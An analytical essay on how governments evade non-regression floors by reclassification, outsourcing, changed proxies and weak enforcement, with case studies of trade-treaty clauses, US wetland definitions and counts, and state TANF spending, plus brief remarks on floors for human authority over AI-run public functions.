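# Circumventing non-regression rules through reclassification, outsourcing and changed measures

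## What a non-regression floor protects and where it can be evaded

A non-regression floor is a rule or binding commitment that forbids a government from letting a protection fall below a level already reached. It is most familiar in environmental law, where Pecchioli (2024), in *Preserving Environmental Safeguards in the Anthropocene*, describes it as a ban on public authorities weakening legal guarantees over time. Similar rules cover workers' rights and public budgets. A government can break such a floor openly by repealing the protection. Governments have also weakened protections while leaving the rule on the statute book, by redefining what it covers, giving the work to someone it does not bind, changing what is measured, or ceasing to enforce it. The same methods would threaten a legal floor on human authority over public functions run by AI. Human authority here means the legal power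 and practical ability of an accountable person to decide a case, or to change or stop what a system decides.

An early environmental floor appeared in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico signed in 1992. It provided that a party "should not waive or otherwise derogate from" its environmental measures to attract investment. The Americans feared that factories would move to Mexico, where compliance might cost less. The post-Brexit agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom contains a floor for labour. According to IPPR's *What does the UK-EU deal mean for workers' rights?*, a briefing from a British think tank, each side undertakes not to reduce its labour and social protections below their level on 31 December 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment. In public spending, the floor is usually a condition on a grant.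 A central government pays a region, and the region must keep its own spending at the level of some earlier year, or at a set share of that level. American officials call this "maintenance of effort".

An ordinary minimum standard, such as a minimum wage, is the same for every employer it covers, and a government that has gone beyond a minimum may return to it. A non-regression floor is based on the government's own past level of protection, so two countries that sign the same clause can owe quite different levels. This can give a cautious government a reason not to improve. The international lawyers Mitchell and Munro (2023), in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, record that New Zealand and Canada raised this objection in United Nations talks on a new environmental treaty. They objected that a non-regression clause might lead states to set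 lower standards at home, so as to stay free to change them later. The force of the objection depends on the reference level, which is the past level or date used to judge whether protection has fallen. The EU–UK agreement has a fixed date, so a government that raised protection in 2022 could reverse the increase without going below the floor. NAFTA's clause had no date and applied to whatever measures were in force, so it covered each new protection.

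Mitchell and Munro count 158 states that have accepted an environmental non-regression clause in at least one investment agreement, and 109 that have done so in at least one trade agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle applies where no text states it. In *Never Look Back*, Bryner (2022) argues that it is already part of national and international environmental law and that judges should apply it. Mitchell and Munro doubt this. The Paris Agreement does require each national climate pledge to go beyond the last one, but they use the negotiating papers to trace that rule to a practical concern that the pledges together fell short of the temperature goal. They also find a general principle of non-regression in only a handful of national legal systems, among them France, Belgium and Hungary. It is therefore safer to assume that a floor protects only what its text covers, and that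 it can be circumvented through whatever the text leaves out.

### Five parts, five points of attack

A floor has five parts. It applies to a protected category, which is a class of things, people, offices or decisions, and it binds a particular body. People judge whether the government has respected the floor by comparing a proxy, a measurable quantity such as acres, money spent or signatures, with a reference level. The fifth part is the enforcer, meaning the inspectors, prosecutors, courts or treaty panels that can impose consequences for a breach. This division is a tool for comparing cases from unrelated fields. No treaty or court uses it, and some cases will involve two parts at once.

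In an open repeal, the government announces that it is lowering the reference level of protection, and voters, courts and treaty partners can see it. The quieter routes leave the reference level unchanged. Reclassification moves something out of the protected category by changing a definition or label, while the thing itself stays the same. Outsourcing transfers a public function from the body bound by the rule to a private firm under contract. A change of proxy keeps the count up while what it used to represent shrinks. Enforcement retreat leaves the rule on the books while officials inspect, prosecute or sanction less.

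Existing treaties leave gaps in what a non-regression floor protects. American agreements with Singapore, Chile and Australia, negotiated around 2003 and 2004, protect only a statute or regulation whose "primary purpose" is to protect the environment or to prevent a danger to life or health, and this test applies to each provision separately. *No Retreat* (Mitchell and Munro, 2019) gives the example of a coal tax that reduces emissions but exists mainly to raise revenue, which falls outside this definition. Some clauses may also exclude an executive policy with no binding instrument behind it, such as the moratorium on new coal leases on US federal land that the first Trump administration reversed. Certain agreements exempt taxes, subsidies or government purchasing, although environmentally related taxes alone make up about a third of the instruments in one OECD database of environmental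 policy. Where a treaty does not define which laws it protects, a government can argue that the measure it is cutting was always meant to serve energy security or public health.

Some agreements bind only the central government. A clause with that limit would not have applied when the Canadian province of Ontario repealed its emissions trading law in 2018. Outsourcing can create a similar gap without any change in the law, since a ban addressed to public authorities may not bind a contractor.

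Australia's renewable energy target shows how a legal measure can diverge from the aim it represents. In 2010 the government aimed to get 20 per cent of the country's electricity from renewable sources by 2020. It used the demand forecasts of the day to write this aim into law as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. The forecasts were too high, and by 2014 the legal target was on course to deliver about 28 per cent. In 2015 Australia cut the target to 33,000 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 23.5 per cent. This lowered the protection by a fifth in gigawatt-hours but still left it above the original aim as a share of supply. Both measures are honest, but a government that can choose between them afterwards is much more likely to pass a non-regression test.

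Non-regression clauses differ most in who can enforce them. Under an investment agreement between Slovakia and Iran, a foreign investor can apparently take the state to arbitration for breaching the clause. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, lets one state bring another before a panel and retaliate economically if it wins. It also keeps a process that lets residents and organisations file a submission asserting that a government is failing to enforce its environmental laws, which the secretariat of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation reviews. Under most EU agreements, though not the one with Britain, a panel's findings are not binding. Other treaties exclude their clauses from dispute settlement entirely. As of 2023, according to Mitchell and Munro, no one had brought a claim directly under a non-regression clause in a trade or investment agreement, so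 much of what follows about wording is informed prediction.

### What the clauses forbid

Almost all of these clauses name the forbidden conduct and limit the ban to certain circumstances, usually those in which the change encourages or affects trade or investment. The table sets out the main ways the clauses define the forbidden conduct, with Mitchell and Munro's readings for the investment treaties.

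| Wording | Example | Conduct it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waive or derogate from a law | Guatemala–Trinidad and Tobago | Exemptions, repeals, and amendments that limit a law's scope or effect | A fall in protection that leaves the law as it was |
| Waive or derogate in a manner that weakens protection | China–Georgia; US–Mexico–Canada | The same acts, but only if protection falls | How to measure the level of protection |
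| Change or relax legislation | Belgium–Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates | Any amendment, even a neutral one | Policies that have no binding legal form |
| Amend or repeal, so far as standards decrease | Brazil's model treaty | Formal lowering of the law | Exemptions from a law that stays the same |
| Weaken or reduce protection, including by failing to enforce | EU–United Kingdom | Lower protection through new law or through neglect | Any fall that does not affect trade or investment |

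An agreement's wording can decide a case. Australia's cut from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours would clearly be a derogation under the agreement between Guatemala and Trinidad and Tobago, because the benchmark there is the law itself. Under the agreement between China and Georgia, the outcome would depend on which measure of protection the panel preferred.

Even the meaning of the standard phrase "waive or derogate" is disputed. Kenneth Vandevelde, a scholar of American investment treaties, reads it as covering departures from a law in force but not amendments to it. Mitchell and Munro disagree because the dictionary sense of "derogate" includes partial repeal by a later act that limits a law's scope. On Vandevelde's reading, a legislature could shrink a protected category by amending its definition. On Mitchell and Munro's reading, that amendment is itself a derogation, and reclassification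 avoids the rule only when officials do it without changing the legislation, through guidance or case-by-case labelling. None of the wordings in the table deals expressly with who performs a protected function. Only the EU–UK text expressly mentions non-enforcement, though other treaties, including the one behind the ruling on Guatemala's labour law, cover it in a separate clause.

### Telling circumvention from legitimate change

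Some reductions in protection correct for a policy's unintended results. In 2005 the Czech Republic set guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, expecting solar plants to produce 15 gigawatt-hours in 2010. The price of solar panels then collapsed, investment surged, and output reached 616 gigawatt-hours in 2010 and 2,182 the year after. Consumers' bills rose steeply and the government reduced its support. When investors sued, one tribunal found that the measures only brought their rate of return back to what the state had first intended. Whether this was a regression depends on the benchmark. Protection fell relative to the guaranteed price, but solar output in 2010 was about forty times what the government had planned for.

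Spain's cut to its solar subsidies is harder to attribute to a forecasting error. By 2012, in the middle of a recession, its accumulated liabilities for renewable subsidies had reached three per cent of national output, and the terms of an international bailout required it to deal with them. Among other steps, it cut the guaranteed price for eligible solar generators by 20 per cent. This was a real reduction in an environmental protection, but for reasons unrelated to evading a non-regression floor.

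Under a test of intent, a judge would ask why the government acted. Some agreements of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) come close to this, since they prohibit a regression only when its "sole intention" is to encourage investment or gain a trade advantage. Governments occasionally state their intent publicly. Australia's government said it was repealing its emissions trading scheme to remove a $15 billion burden on investment, and Mitchell and Munro think a statement of that sort would probably settle a case in which the link to investment was otherwise indirect. But few governments announce an evasion. Cabinets act from several motives at once, a single respectable purpose is enough to defeat a "sole intention" test, and careful officials leave the other purposes out of the record. The intent that matters in these treaties is also to attract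 capital rather than to evade the floor, so a ministry that redefined a protected category merely to save money could pass.

A test based on effect avoids the need to establish motives. Most treaty clauses lean towards such a test, making no allowance for a government's reasons. This approach has three difficulties. First, it catches sensible corrections as well as evasions. Mitchell and Munro warn that the Czech and Spanish cuts might breach these clauses, although several tribunals had accepted the cuts as reasonable under other treaty standards. Second, an effect has to be measured against a baseline and attributed to a cause, and the Australian figures show how much the result can depend on the baseline. Third, the treaties look at effects on trade or investment, a condition that the legal scholar Tamara Hervey calls "the crucial part" in her account of the EU–UK labour clause. A cut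 in safety rules for municipal gardeners, for example, could injure the gardeners without affecting trade between the EU and the UK.

Human-rights law has a better arrangement, in which a fall in protection obliges the government, which holds the documents, to justify it. John Knox, reporting to the United Nations on human rights and the environment, described a strong presumption against backward steps in the right to health. A state that deliberately takes one must prove that it first considered all the alternatives, and must justify the step in light of its other rights obligations. Bryner likewise would let governments relax environmental rules only with a clear justification.

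That order also suits cases outside human rights. The first question is whether protection fell for the people or things it was meant to cover while the rule was still formally satisfied. If it did, the government has to point to a changed circumstance or a competing public interest that required this particular change. Proof of bad intent strengthens the case against the government but is not essential. The Czech cut passes this test, and the Spanish one probably does too. Relabelling something that has not changed is much harder to defend.

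The cases ahead differ in legal force. Some concern binding floors, such as the American rule on state welfare spending. The promise to maintain America's wetlands was a political pledge. Others, such as European law on automated decisions, involve ordinary minimum safeguards, which are not defined by a past level. These are still informative because only the reference level is unique to a floor. A minimum safeguard also has a protected category, a body that it binds, some proxy for compliance and an enforcer, and a government can manipulate those four parts in the same way. The cases do not all carry the same weight as evidence. A pledge can show how officials treat a count when nobody can sue them over it. A case about a minimum safeguard can show that a way around the rule exists, but not whether a court would have closed it under a true floor. A model clause on human authority would need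 all five parts and could be evaded through any of them.

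## American wetlands: a changed definition and a count that included ponds

The American pledge of "no net loss" of wetlands had most of the parts of a non-regression floor, but no enforcer. Its protected category was wetlands, meaning marshes, swamps, bogs and ground that floods for part of the year. Its proxy was acres, and its reference level was the area that remained when George H. W. Bush made the pledge. The National Wetlands Policy Forum, a panel of state and local officials, environmentalists and regulated businesses, recommended the goal in 1988. Bush adopted it in his presidential campaign that year, and it became a presidential goal when he took office in January 1989. "All existing wetlands, no matter how small, should be preserved," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers New Wetlands Policy; Critics Assail It*. Because the pledge was not a statute, a fall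 in the acreage would not in itself have given anyone grounds to sue. Blumm (1994) records in *The Clinton Wetlands Plan* that the next administration promised only to write the goal into an executive order.

The Clean Water Act provided binding protection. It forbids filling a wetland without a permit, except for some activities such as routine farming. The Army Corps of Engineers issues the permits, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the final say on which land the Act covers. The Act sets no minimum for the country's total wetland acreage, but it affected the pledge in practice because officials could refuse a permit or require the developer to restore or create wetland elsewhere. Developers needed no permit and owed no replacement for land that did not count as a wetland.

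### The 1991 proposal to revise the manual

The federal regulations define a wetland as land that water floods or saturates often enough, and for long enough, to support plants adapted to saturated soil. That definition is too general to show where a wetland ends in a particular field, so officials use a delineation manual, which turns each phrase into a test of the site's water, soil and plants. The National Research Council's *Wetlands* (1995), a scientific review that Congress ordered, compares the manuals of the period. The Corps published its manual in 1987. In 1989 the Corps, the EPA, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Soil Conservation Service agreed on a joint manual that classified much more land as wetland. The Bush administration proposed a revision in August 1991.

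| Test | 1987 Corps manual | 1989 joint manual | 1991 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of flooding or saturation | More than 12.5% of the growing season, or 5–12.5% with other evidence | 7 days in the growing season | 15 consecutive days of flooding, or 21 of saturation, in the growing season |
| Depth of the water | Within 12 inches of the surface | Within about 6 to 18 inches, depending on the soil | At the surface |
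| Plants | More than half of the dominant species can live in wetlands | The same, or a prevalence index below 3.0 | A prevalence index below 3.0, with listed exceptions |
| Proof | Each factor separately, though indirect signs count | Strong evidence of two factors can establish the third | Separate field evidence for every factor |

The 1991 proposal's strictness came more from the depth of water it required than from the number of days. The 1987 manual accepted a water table a foot down, because soil draws water upwards, which can saturate roots under ground that looks dry. The 1991 proposal required the water to reach the surface, although, as Blumm points out, wetland plants and soils can persist without this. Its requirement of 15 or 21 days fell between the 1987 manual's two thresholds, which in a 200-day growing season were 10 days of wetness with supporting evidence and 25 without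 it.

The plant test was also stricter than it looks. A prevalence index gives each species a score from 1, for plants that almost always grow in wetlands, to 5, for plants that almost never do, and averages the scores across the site. Species that grow equally well in or out of wetlands score 3. A wood made up entirely of such species would pass the 1987 test, since all of its dominant plants can live in wetlands. Its index would be exactly 3.0, so it would fail the 1991 test unless one of the exceptions applied.

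Proof mattered most for land that is wet only in some seasons. Under the 1989 manual, an official who visited such a site in a dry month could infer earlier flooding from wetland soils and plants. The 1991 proposal did not accept either as evidence of water and required separate evidence of how long the flooding or saturation had lasted.

A technical document would have moved the wetland boundary without any change to the land or the regulatory definition. A treaty clause that covers only changes to legislation would not apply to this kind of reclassification through guidance.

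The White House said it wanted "a common-sense definition" that balanced conservation with economic growth. Its spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, said that people who thought every mud puddle was a wetland would naturally complain. When asked whether the pledge was dead, he said "'no net loss' is still our policy." The plan also provided for buying up to a million acres of wetland and restoring some on federal property.

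The administration had a reasonable complaint about the 1989 manual. One of its press officers said the manual had doubled the amount of protected land ten days before Bush took office and had brought "floods of complaints" from landowners. By some accounts, half of Vermont could have counted as wetland. A pledge made in 1988 did not obviously cover land that officials began to treat as wetland only in January 1989. That is an argument for returning to the 1987 manual, but the 1991 proposal went further. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA to Adopt Compromise on Wetlands* described the 1987 rules as more restrictive than the 1991 package, so protection would have fallen below the level set by either manual.

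The same four agencies sent teams to hundreds of sites to try out the proposal. The White House ordered their reports kept secret, but newspapers obtained them that November. The Los Angeles Times' *Experts Assail Proposed Rules for Wetlands* gives the results by region:

- In New England, 15 of the 18 sites would have shrunk, by anything from 5 to 100 per cent. The team estimated losses of 256,000 acres in Connecticut, 197,000 in Massachusetts and 1.6 million in Maine.
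- In West Virginia, none of the 18 sites would have qualified.
- In Florida, 80,000 acres inside Everglades National Park and 110,000 next to it would have ceased to be wetlands.
- In the Corps' Missouri River division, 9 million protected acres might have fallen by a third.
- In California, Arizona and Nevada, the team concluded that the revised criteria, particularly the one for water, would remove most wetlands in the American West from regulation.

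The three New England states come to about 2.05 million acres. The whole country was then losing some 290,000 acres of wetland a year, so in those states alone a new manual would have removed an area equal to seven years of national losses from the protected category. However, land that leaves the category is not drained immediately, and the teams were comparing the proposal with the broad 1989 manual, so some of the reduction would only have undone the recent expansion. That expansion explains little of the reduction in the Everglades, and it does not answer the scientific criticism. A team in the Corps' South Atlantic division found "little or no scientific evidence" for any particular number of days and recommended deleting the 15-day and 21-day requirements.

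A day after the reports appeared, officials told reporters that the policy was under review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Aides Said to Rethink Wetlands Policy Changes*. Congress was at least as worried about too much protection as too little. More than 160 members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the rules, and Congress barred the Corps from using the 1989 manual and directed it back to the 1987 one. The EPA kept the 1989 manual until January 1993, when its administrator, William Reilly, also adopted the 1987 version, without consulting the White House. In August 1993 the Clinton administration withdrew the 1991 proposal, which had never taken effect, calling it "technically flawed". Critics could quote the pledge as a standard, but their evidence came from the agencies' own scientists and reached the public only because someone leaked it.

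A second reclassification from the same years did take effect. In 1990 the Corps issued a guidance letter exempting "prior converted cropland", meaning wetland that farmers had drained and planted before 23 December 1985. The Clinton plan put the exemption into the regulations, where it covered more than 53 million acres. Land with this label needs no permit "regardless of the characteristics of the land," in the National Research Council's words. Environmentalists objected that the exemption was inconsistent with no net loss. The exemption is easier to defend than the 1991 proposal, because drainage and ploughing had already changed most of this land before anyone relabelled it. But it depends on the land's history rather than its present condition, so it also covers fields where wetland would return if farming stopped.

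### The 2006 pond count

The Fish and Wildlife Service counts the nation's wetlands using a different definition from the permit programme's, so a narrower permit manual would not have directly improved the national figures. The Service would still have recorded the loss of a marsh that no longer needed a permit. Using a separate definition is a useful safeguard, but it did not prevent a different problem.

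On 30 March 2006 the Secretary of the Interior, Gale Norton, announced the first net gain in wetlands since the Service's records began in 1954. The Department of the Interior's *Secretaries Norton And Johanns Commend Gains In U.S. Wetlands* (2006) gives the figures for 1998 to 2004. The country lost 523,500 acres of swamp and marsh and gained 715,300 acres of shallow-water wetlands, chiefly ponds:

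715,300 − 523,500 = 191,800 acres

For every 100 acres of swamp or marsh lost, the count included about 137 acres of new shallow water. The new ponds included water traps on golf courses, ornamental ponds in housing developments and stormwater basins. Without the gain in shallow water, the headline figure would have been a loss of more than half a million acres.

Critics accused the government of misleading the public. Julie Sibbing of the National Wildlife Federation said that ponds were not wetlands. In NHPR's *Interior Department Claims Wetlands Gain*, by the National Public Radio journalist Elizabeth Shogren, Norton replied that the survey had always included ponds and was not presented as a measure of quality. One of her officials compared it to a census, which records how many people live in a place but not what furniture they have. The survey, Dahl's *Status and Trends of Wetlands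 in the Conterminous United States*, states in its preface that it draws no conclusions about trends in quality.

Norton's reply is correct but incomplete. Nobody had altered the definition to produce a gain, and the department disclosed both the lost marshes and the golf-course ponds in its own press release. Analysts also conducted the survey carefully, comparing satellite and aerial images of almost 4,700 plots and checking some on the ground.

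In 2004 President George W. Bush had replaced "no net loss" with a promise to increase both the quantity and the quality of wetlands. Norton said the country was "certainly on the way to meeting that goal," but the survey measured only acreage and could not show whether quality had improved. Patrick Megonigal, a wetlands ecologist at the Smithsonian Institution, compared a forested wetland in Maryland with a new storm-water pond beside it for Shogren. He explained that both filter pollution, reduce flooding and shelter wildlife, but that the forest does all of this much better. Fine clay particles stick to stems and fallen leaves as water moves through the trees. In the pond, much of the pollution stays suspended, and a heavy storm washes it into rivers.

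A proxy can therefore mislead without anyone altering it, because the mix of things it counts can change. Acres were a fair guide in the decades after the 1950s, when the country was losing almost 500,000 acres of wetland a year. Shallow-water gains at the 1998–2004 rate, roughly 119,000 acres a year, would not have hidden a loss of that size. Once the destruction of marshes had slowed, the same ponds were enough to turn a loss into a gain. Like outside money that a state counts toward its own spending requirement, the ponds were real additions that did not replace what had been lost. A rule on human authority that counted officials' signatures could fail in the same way if officials kept signing but spent less time on each case.

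The remedy is easy because the Service already recorded the types separately. If the pledge had set separate baselines for vegetated wetlands and open water, the results would have shown a failure on the first and a gain on the second. Counting acres by type would still miss the poor condition of a surviving marsh, but new golf course ponds could no longer offset the loss of a swamp.

The survey's timing also made the 2006 figure look better. The survey ended in 2004, before Hurricanes Katrina and Rita destroyed about 100 square miles (64,000 acres) of coastal marsh, equal to a third of the six-year net gain. In 2024 the Service reported a net loss of about 221,000 acres for 2009 to 2019. Vegetated wetlands shrank by about 670,000 acres, so growth in ponds and other unvegetated types again made the total look much better than the record for marshes and swamps.

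### *Sackett* and the proposals of 2025 and 2026

The most recent dispute is about which wetlands federal law covers, not what a wetland is. The Clean Water Act applies to "waters of the United States". In May 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* that this phrase covers only "relatively permanent, standing or continuously flowing" bodies of water, such as rivers and lakes. A wetland qualifies only if it has a continuous surface connection to one of them, "making it difficult to determine where the 'water' ends and the 'wetland' begins." A wetland without that connection is not covered, even if it is close to a river.

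In September 2023 the EPA and the Army, which administer the Act together, amended their regulations to fit the ruling. Under the amended rule, the Act covers a stream if it flows continuously at certain times of year, and for more than a short time after rain. It also covers a wetland that touches a covered water, even if the wetland's own water stays below ground.

Under the second Trump administration, the two agencies have proposed to go further. Their proposed rule of November 2025, EPA (2025), relies on a "wet season", roughly the months when more water falls as rain and snow than evaporates. In September 2026 they proposed a stricter alternative in a supplemental notice, EPA's *Updated Definition of "Waters of the United States"* (2026). It uses the word "perennial", defined as having water every day of the year in ordinary conditions.

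| | What the Court held in 2023 | November 2025 proposal | September 2026 alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams, lakes and other waters | "Relatively permanent", with no number of days | Water all year or at least through the wet season | Water every day of the year in ordinary conditions |
| Wetlands | A continuous surface connection that makes the boundary hard to find | Contact with a covered water, and surface water at least through the wet season | Year-round surface water that joins the covered water, and only the part of the wetland where it does |
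| Interruptions | Low tides and dry spells may break the connection temporarily | The ground may dry out outside the wet season | One regular dry period of up to 30 days a year, with separate allowances for unusual dry spells and severe drought |

Under the 2026 version, a stream that dries up for 30 days every August would keep its protection, but one that usually dries up twice a year, for ten days each time, would lose it. Only the two worst of the four official grades of drought would excuse a longer dry period, and after five years the agencies would treat the drought as normal and end the protection. The 1991 manual had caused an outcry by requiring 15 days of standing water. The 2026 alternative would require about 335, although it decides federal coverage rather than whether land is a wetland.

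### How much land the proposals affect

The most quoted figure for the 2025 proposal is that 19 per cent of the mapped wetlands in the lower 48 states, about 17.4 million acres, would remain under federal protection. *Trump plan waives protection for 80% of US wetlands* (2025), by the E&E News reporter Willson, takes this figure from the agencies' own analysis. The share would be about 5 per cent in Iowa and 2.4 per cent in Arizona. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, uses its own mapping in *U.S. Wetlands and Streams Are Already Losing Protections* and estimates that at least 86 per cent of freshwater wetlands would lack protection.

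Neither number measures how much protection the proposal would remove. According to a footnote in the 2026 notice, the agencies' table shows wetlands that may have surface water during the wet season. It does not show whether they also touch a covered water, so the protected area could be smaller than 19 per cent. The other 81 per cent includes wetlands that had already lost federal protection under *Sackett*, so the headline overstates the effect of the proposed rule. A proper estimate would start from the wetlands that the Act covers today, but the agencies say they have no reliable national data on these.

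The agencies give no acreage for the 2026 alternative, but they expect that most wetlands now protected because they adjoin a covered water would fail the test, since "most wetlands do not contain perennial surface water." For streams, they cite a national map on which 21 per cent of the mileage is perennial and 55 per cent intermittent. They expect that most intermittent streams would fail, with the greatest effect in the arid West. NRDC's *Trump Administration Takes Another Swing at Dismantling Clean Water Protections* says that virtually all wetlands and more than three quarters of streams would go without federal protection. The claim about streams fits the map, but it too includes waters that have no protection now, such as channels that flow only after rain.

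### What the Court required and what the agencies chose

The agencies present both versions as ways of carrying out *Sackett*. The ruling did require them to stop regulating wetlands with no continuous surface connection to a covered water. Under the test of justification set out earlier, this part of the reduction is not an evasion, because a changed circumstance required it.

*Sackett* is less clear about whether the connection must consist of water. The agencies argue that a wetland with a dry surface that merely touches a river is not hard to tell apart from it, because anyone can see where the river stops. Some federal trial courts have read the ruling that way. But the Court wrote of a surface connection, not a surface water connection, and it cited with approval an older case that protected wetlands simply because they adjoined a navigable waterway. The agencies acknowledge in their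 notice that other lower courts have held that *Sackett* does not require a surface water connection. The question is therefore open, and the agencies have chosen the less protective answer.

The agencies chose the numbers of days themselves, since the Court gave none. They concede in the notice that no precise, scientifically grounded national limit exists for a temporary interruption. They defend 30 days as roughly a month, a limit that would be easy to administer and that landowners could check by looking, without hiring a consultant. Clarity matters because the agencies have revised the definition five times in eleven years and people who misjudge it can break the law. But almost any number of days would give a clear limit. The agencies had also asked about limits of 90 and 270 days of flow. Commenters pointed to *Rapanos v. United States*, the 2006 case from which *Sackett* took its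 test, where the leading opinion gave a stream flowing 290 days a year as an example of one that might qualify. That stream is dry for 75 days, so it would normally lose protection under the 2026 alternative.

The agencies have offered a wet-season test and a year-round test as readings of *Sackett*, and both remain under consideration. If the wet-season test complies with *Sackett*, the judgment does not require the narrower year-round test.

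The agencies also say that the effects on wetlands cannot decide where the Act's coverage ends, because the Court wrote that the Act does not define the EPA's authority by "ecological importance". This is a fair reading of the limits of their power, but a weaker reason for ignoring the effects when choosing between two definitions they regard as lawful. Under a true non-regression floor, they would have to justify that choice.

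Neither version was in force in early December 2026. The comment period on the alternative closed on 9 October, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Wake Me Up When September Ends* (2026), and the agencies had not issued a final rule. The agencies stress that states may still protect whatever the federal definition leaves out, and the firm expects some to do so. But about half the states have no wetland protections of their own and rely on the federal Act. The agencies also acknowledge in the notice that some states have laws restricting them from going beyond federal rules.

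## Welfare spending in the United States: counting outside money toward a state floor

Unlike the wetlands pledge, which had no penalty behind it, the American welfare law of 1996 sets a binding floor on state spending, and a state that falls below it loses federal money. The law created Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a fixed federal grant of about $16.5 billion a year that states spend on cash benefits and many other services for low-income families. Under the programme TANF replaced, the federal government reimbursed a share of whatever a state spent, so a state that cut its own budget also lost federal money. The fixed grant removed that deterrent. Kay Brown, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told a House subcommittee that states could use the grant to replace their own money and spend the savings on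 other programmes or tax cuts (*Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*, 2012). Congress set the floor, called a maintenance-of-effort rule, to prevent this.

Each state must spend at least 80 per cent of what it spent in fiscal year 1994 on the old welfare programmes and related child care. The share drops to 75 per cent if enough of the families on its rolls are working or preparing for work, a test known as the work participation rate. If a state falls short, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must cut its next annual grant by the amount of the shortfall. To get extra federal money from a contingency fund, a state must spend 100 per cent of the 1994 amount.

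### A floor fixed in 1994 dollars

Congress has never adjusted these amounts for inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2025), a primer from Congress's research office, the minimum for all states together was $10.5 billion in 2023. At 80 per cent it would have been $11.0 billion, which gives the 1994 spending behind it. The same primer estimates that inflation has halved the value of the federal grant since 1995, and a state floor written in dollars loses value at the same rate:

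- State spending in 1994: $11.0 billion ÷ 0.80 = about $13.7 billion
- The 2023 minimum in mid-1990s dollars: $10.5 billion × 0.50 = about $5.3 billion
- What remains of the 1994 effort: 5.3 ÷ 13.7 = about 38 per cent

The floor was set at 75 or 80 per cent of a state's 1994 spending, but after inflation it now equals less than 40 per cent of that spending. This figure comes from *Strengthening Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) as a Safety Net* (2023), a rule proposed by the Administration for Children and Families, the part of HHS that runs the programme. The same document elsewhere puts the remainder at about 50 per cent, which seems to account for inflation but not for the floor having started below the full 1994 amount.

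The number of poor children fell, so the federal grant per poor child dropped by 35 per cent in real terms between 1995 and 2023, less than the drop of half in the total grant. The number of families receiving assistance fell much further, from 5.1 million in 1994 to about a million in 2024. But this is weak evidence that need fell, because the share of eligible families receiving cash assistance also dropped, from almost 70 per cent in 1997 to 21 per cent in 2019.

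This erosion required no action by the states. Congress set the reference level in dollars and did not adjust it afterwards, and a government can fully comply with such a floor while the protection shrinks every year. Similarly, a floor on human authority that fixed the number of officials reviewing cases would weaken as the number of cases grew.

The 1994 baseline also preserved the differences between states. In 2023 the required spending per poor child ranged from $134 in Mississippi to $2,714 in the District of Columbia.

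### Counting what charities spend

The statute measures "total expenditures by the State". In 2004 HHS issued guidance that let states also count money and services from charities, companies and other private bodies. In it, HHS acknowledged that the welfare law did not explicitly provide for this, and relied on general federal cost-sharing rules. HHS wrote the policy into its regulations in 2006 and received no comments on it.

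To count an outside organisation's spending, a state needs an agreement with it and may include only services that fit the programme's purposes and go to eligible families. In Ohio, the association of food banks reports what it spent, the value of the food it gave away and how many people it served. State officials estimate what share of those people were eligible for TANF and count that share of the total. New Hampshire has counted after-school activities run by a YMCA and a Boys and Girls Club. The House Ways and Means Committee (2017), in material from a 2012 hearing, also describes states multiplying volunteers' unpaid hours by an estimated wage and reporting the result as spending.

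The food and the after-school clubs that states count are real, as were the ponds in the wetland survey. But when a state starts counting the work of a food bank that was already feeding poor families, the food bank doesn't feed any more of them, and the state can spend less of its own money.

GAO surveyed every state twice about counting private spending. *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2012) found that three states did so in 2007 and 13 did in 2011. The follow-up, *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2016), found that the number peaked at 24 in 2010 and was 16 in 2015. In all, 29 states had done so at least once since 2007. For *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2024), GAO questioned only eight states, of which Ohio and New Mexico still counted private spending. The table shows private spending as a share of what selected states reported.

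| State | 2011 | Latest year claimed, 2012–2015 | 2023 (share of the required minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 46.4% | 59.8% | Not examined |
| Utah | 49.4% | 14.0% | Not examined |
| Alabama | Under 1% | 38.5% | Not examined |
| Missouri | None | 33.8% | Not examined |
| Colorado | 20.3% | 10.2% | Not examined |
| Ohio | 7.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| New Mexico | None | 4.3% | 15.0% |

Alabama's share rose from almost nothing to more than a third within four years. The state probably changed what it claimed, since its charities are unlikely to have grown that fast.

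The federal proposal of 2023 mentions an unnamed state that counted $99 million of private money toward an obligation of $173 million. The figures match Georgia, whose 75 per cent floor is $173 million and whose 1994 spending was therefore about $231 million. By counting the private money, Georgia could meet its obligation with $74 million of public funds, or 32 per cent of its 1994 spending, not adjusted for inflation. The 2023 claims are much smaller, at roughly $34 million in Ohio and $5 million in New Mexico when the percentages are applied to the two states' minimums for that year.

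There is no national figure after 2015, since states do not have to report where the spending they claim came from.

### Counting programmes that already exist

States can also reach the floor by relabelling their own spending. The 1996 law gives TANF four purposes: helping needy families care for children at home, ending parents' dependence on benefits through work and marriage, reducing births outside marriage, and encouraging two-parent families. Pre-school classes, tax credits, youth clubs and child protection can all qualify. Officials in Illinois and Massachusetts told GAO that they look for existing programmes that fit these purposes and count the spending toward either the federal grant or the state's own obligation.

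Spending counts toward the floor only if it goes to eligible families, generally those with children and an income below a limit. But each state sets its own limit, and the Administration for Children and Families found that some TANF and state money supported families with incomes up to four times the federal poverty line. Whereas officials in the wetland cases weakened protection by narrowing a definition, widening the definition of welfare weakens a spending floor because more existing spending counts and less new money is needed.

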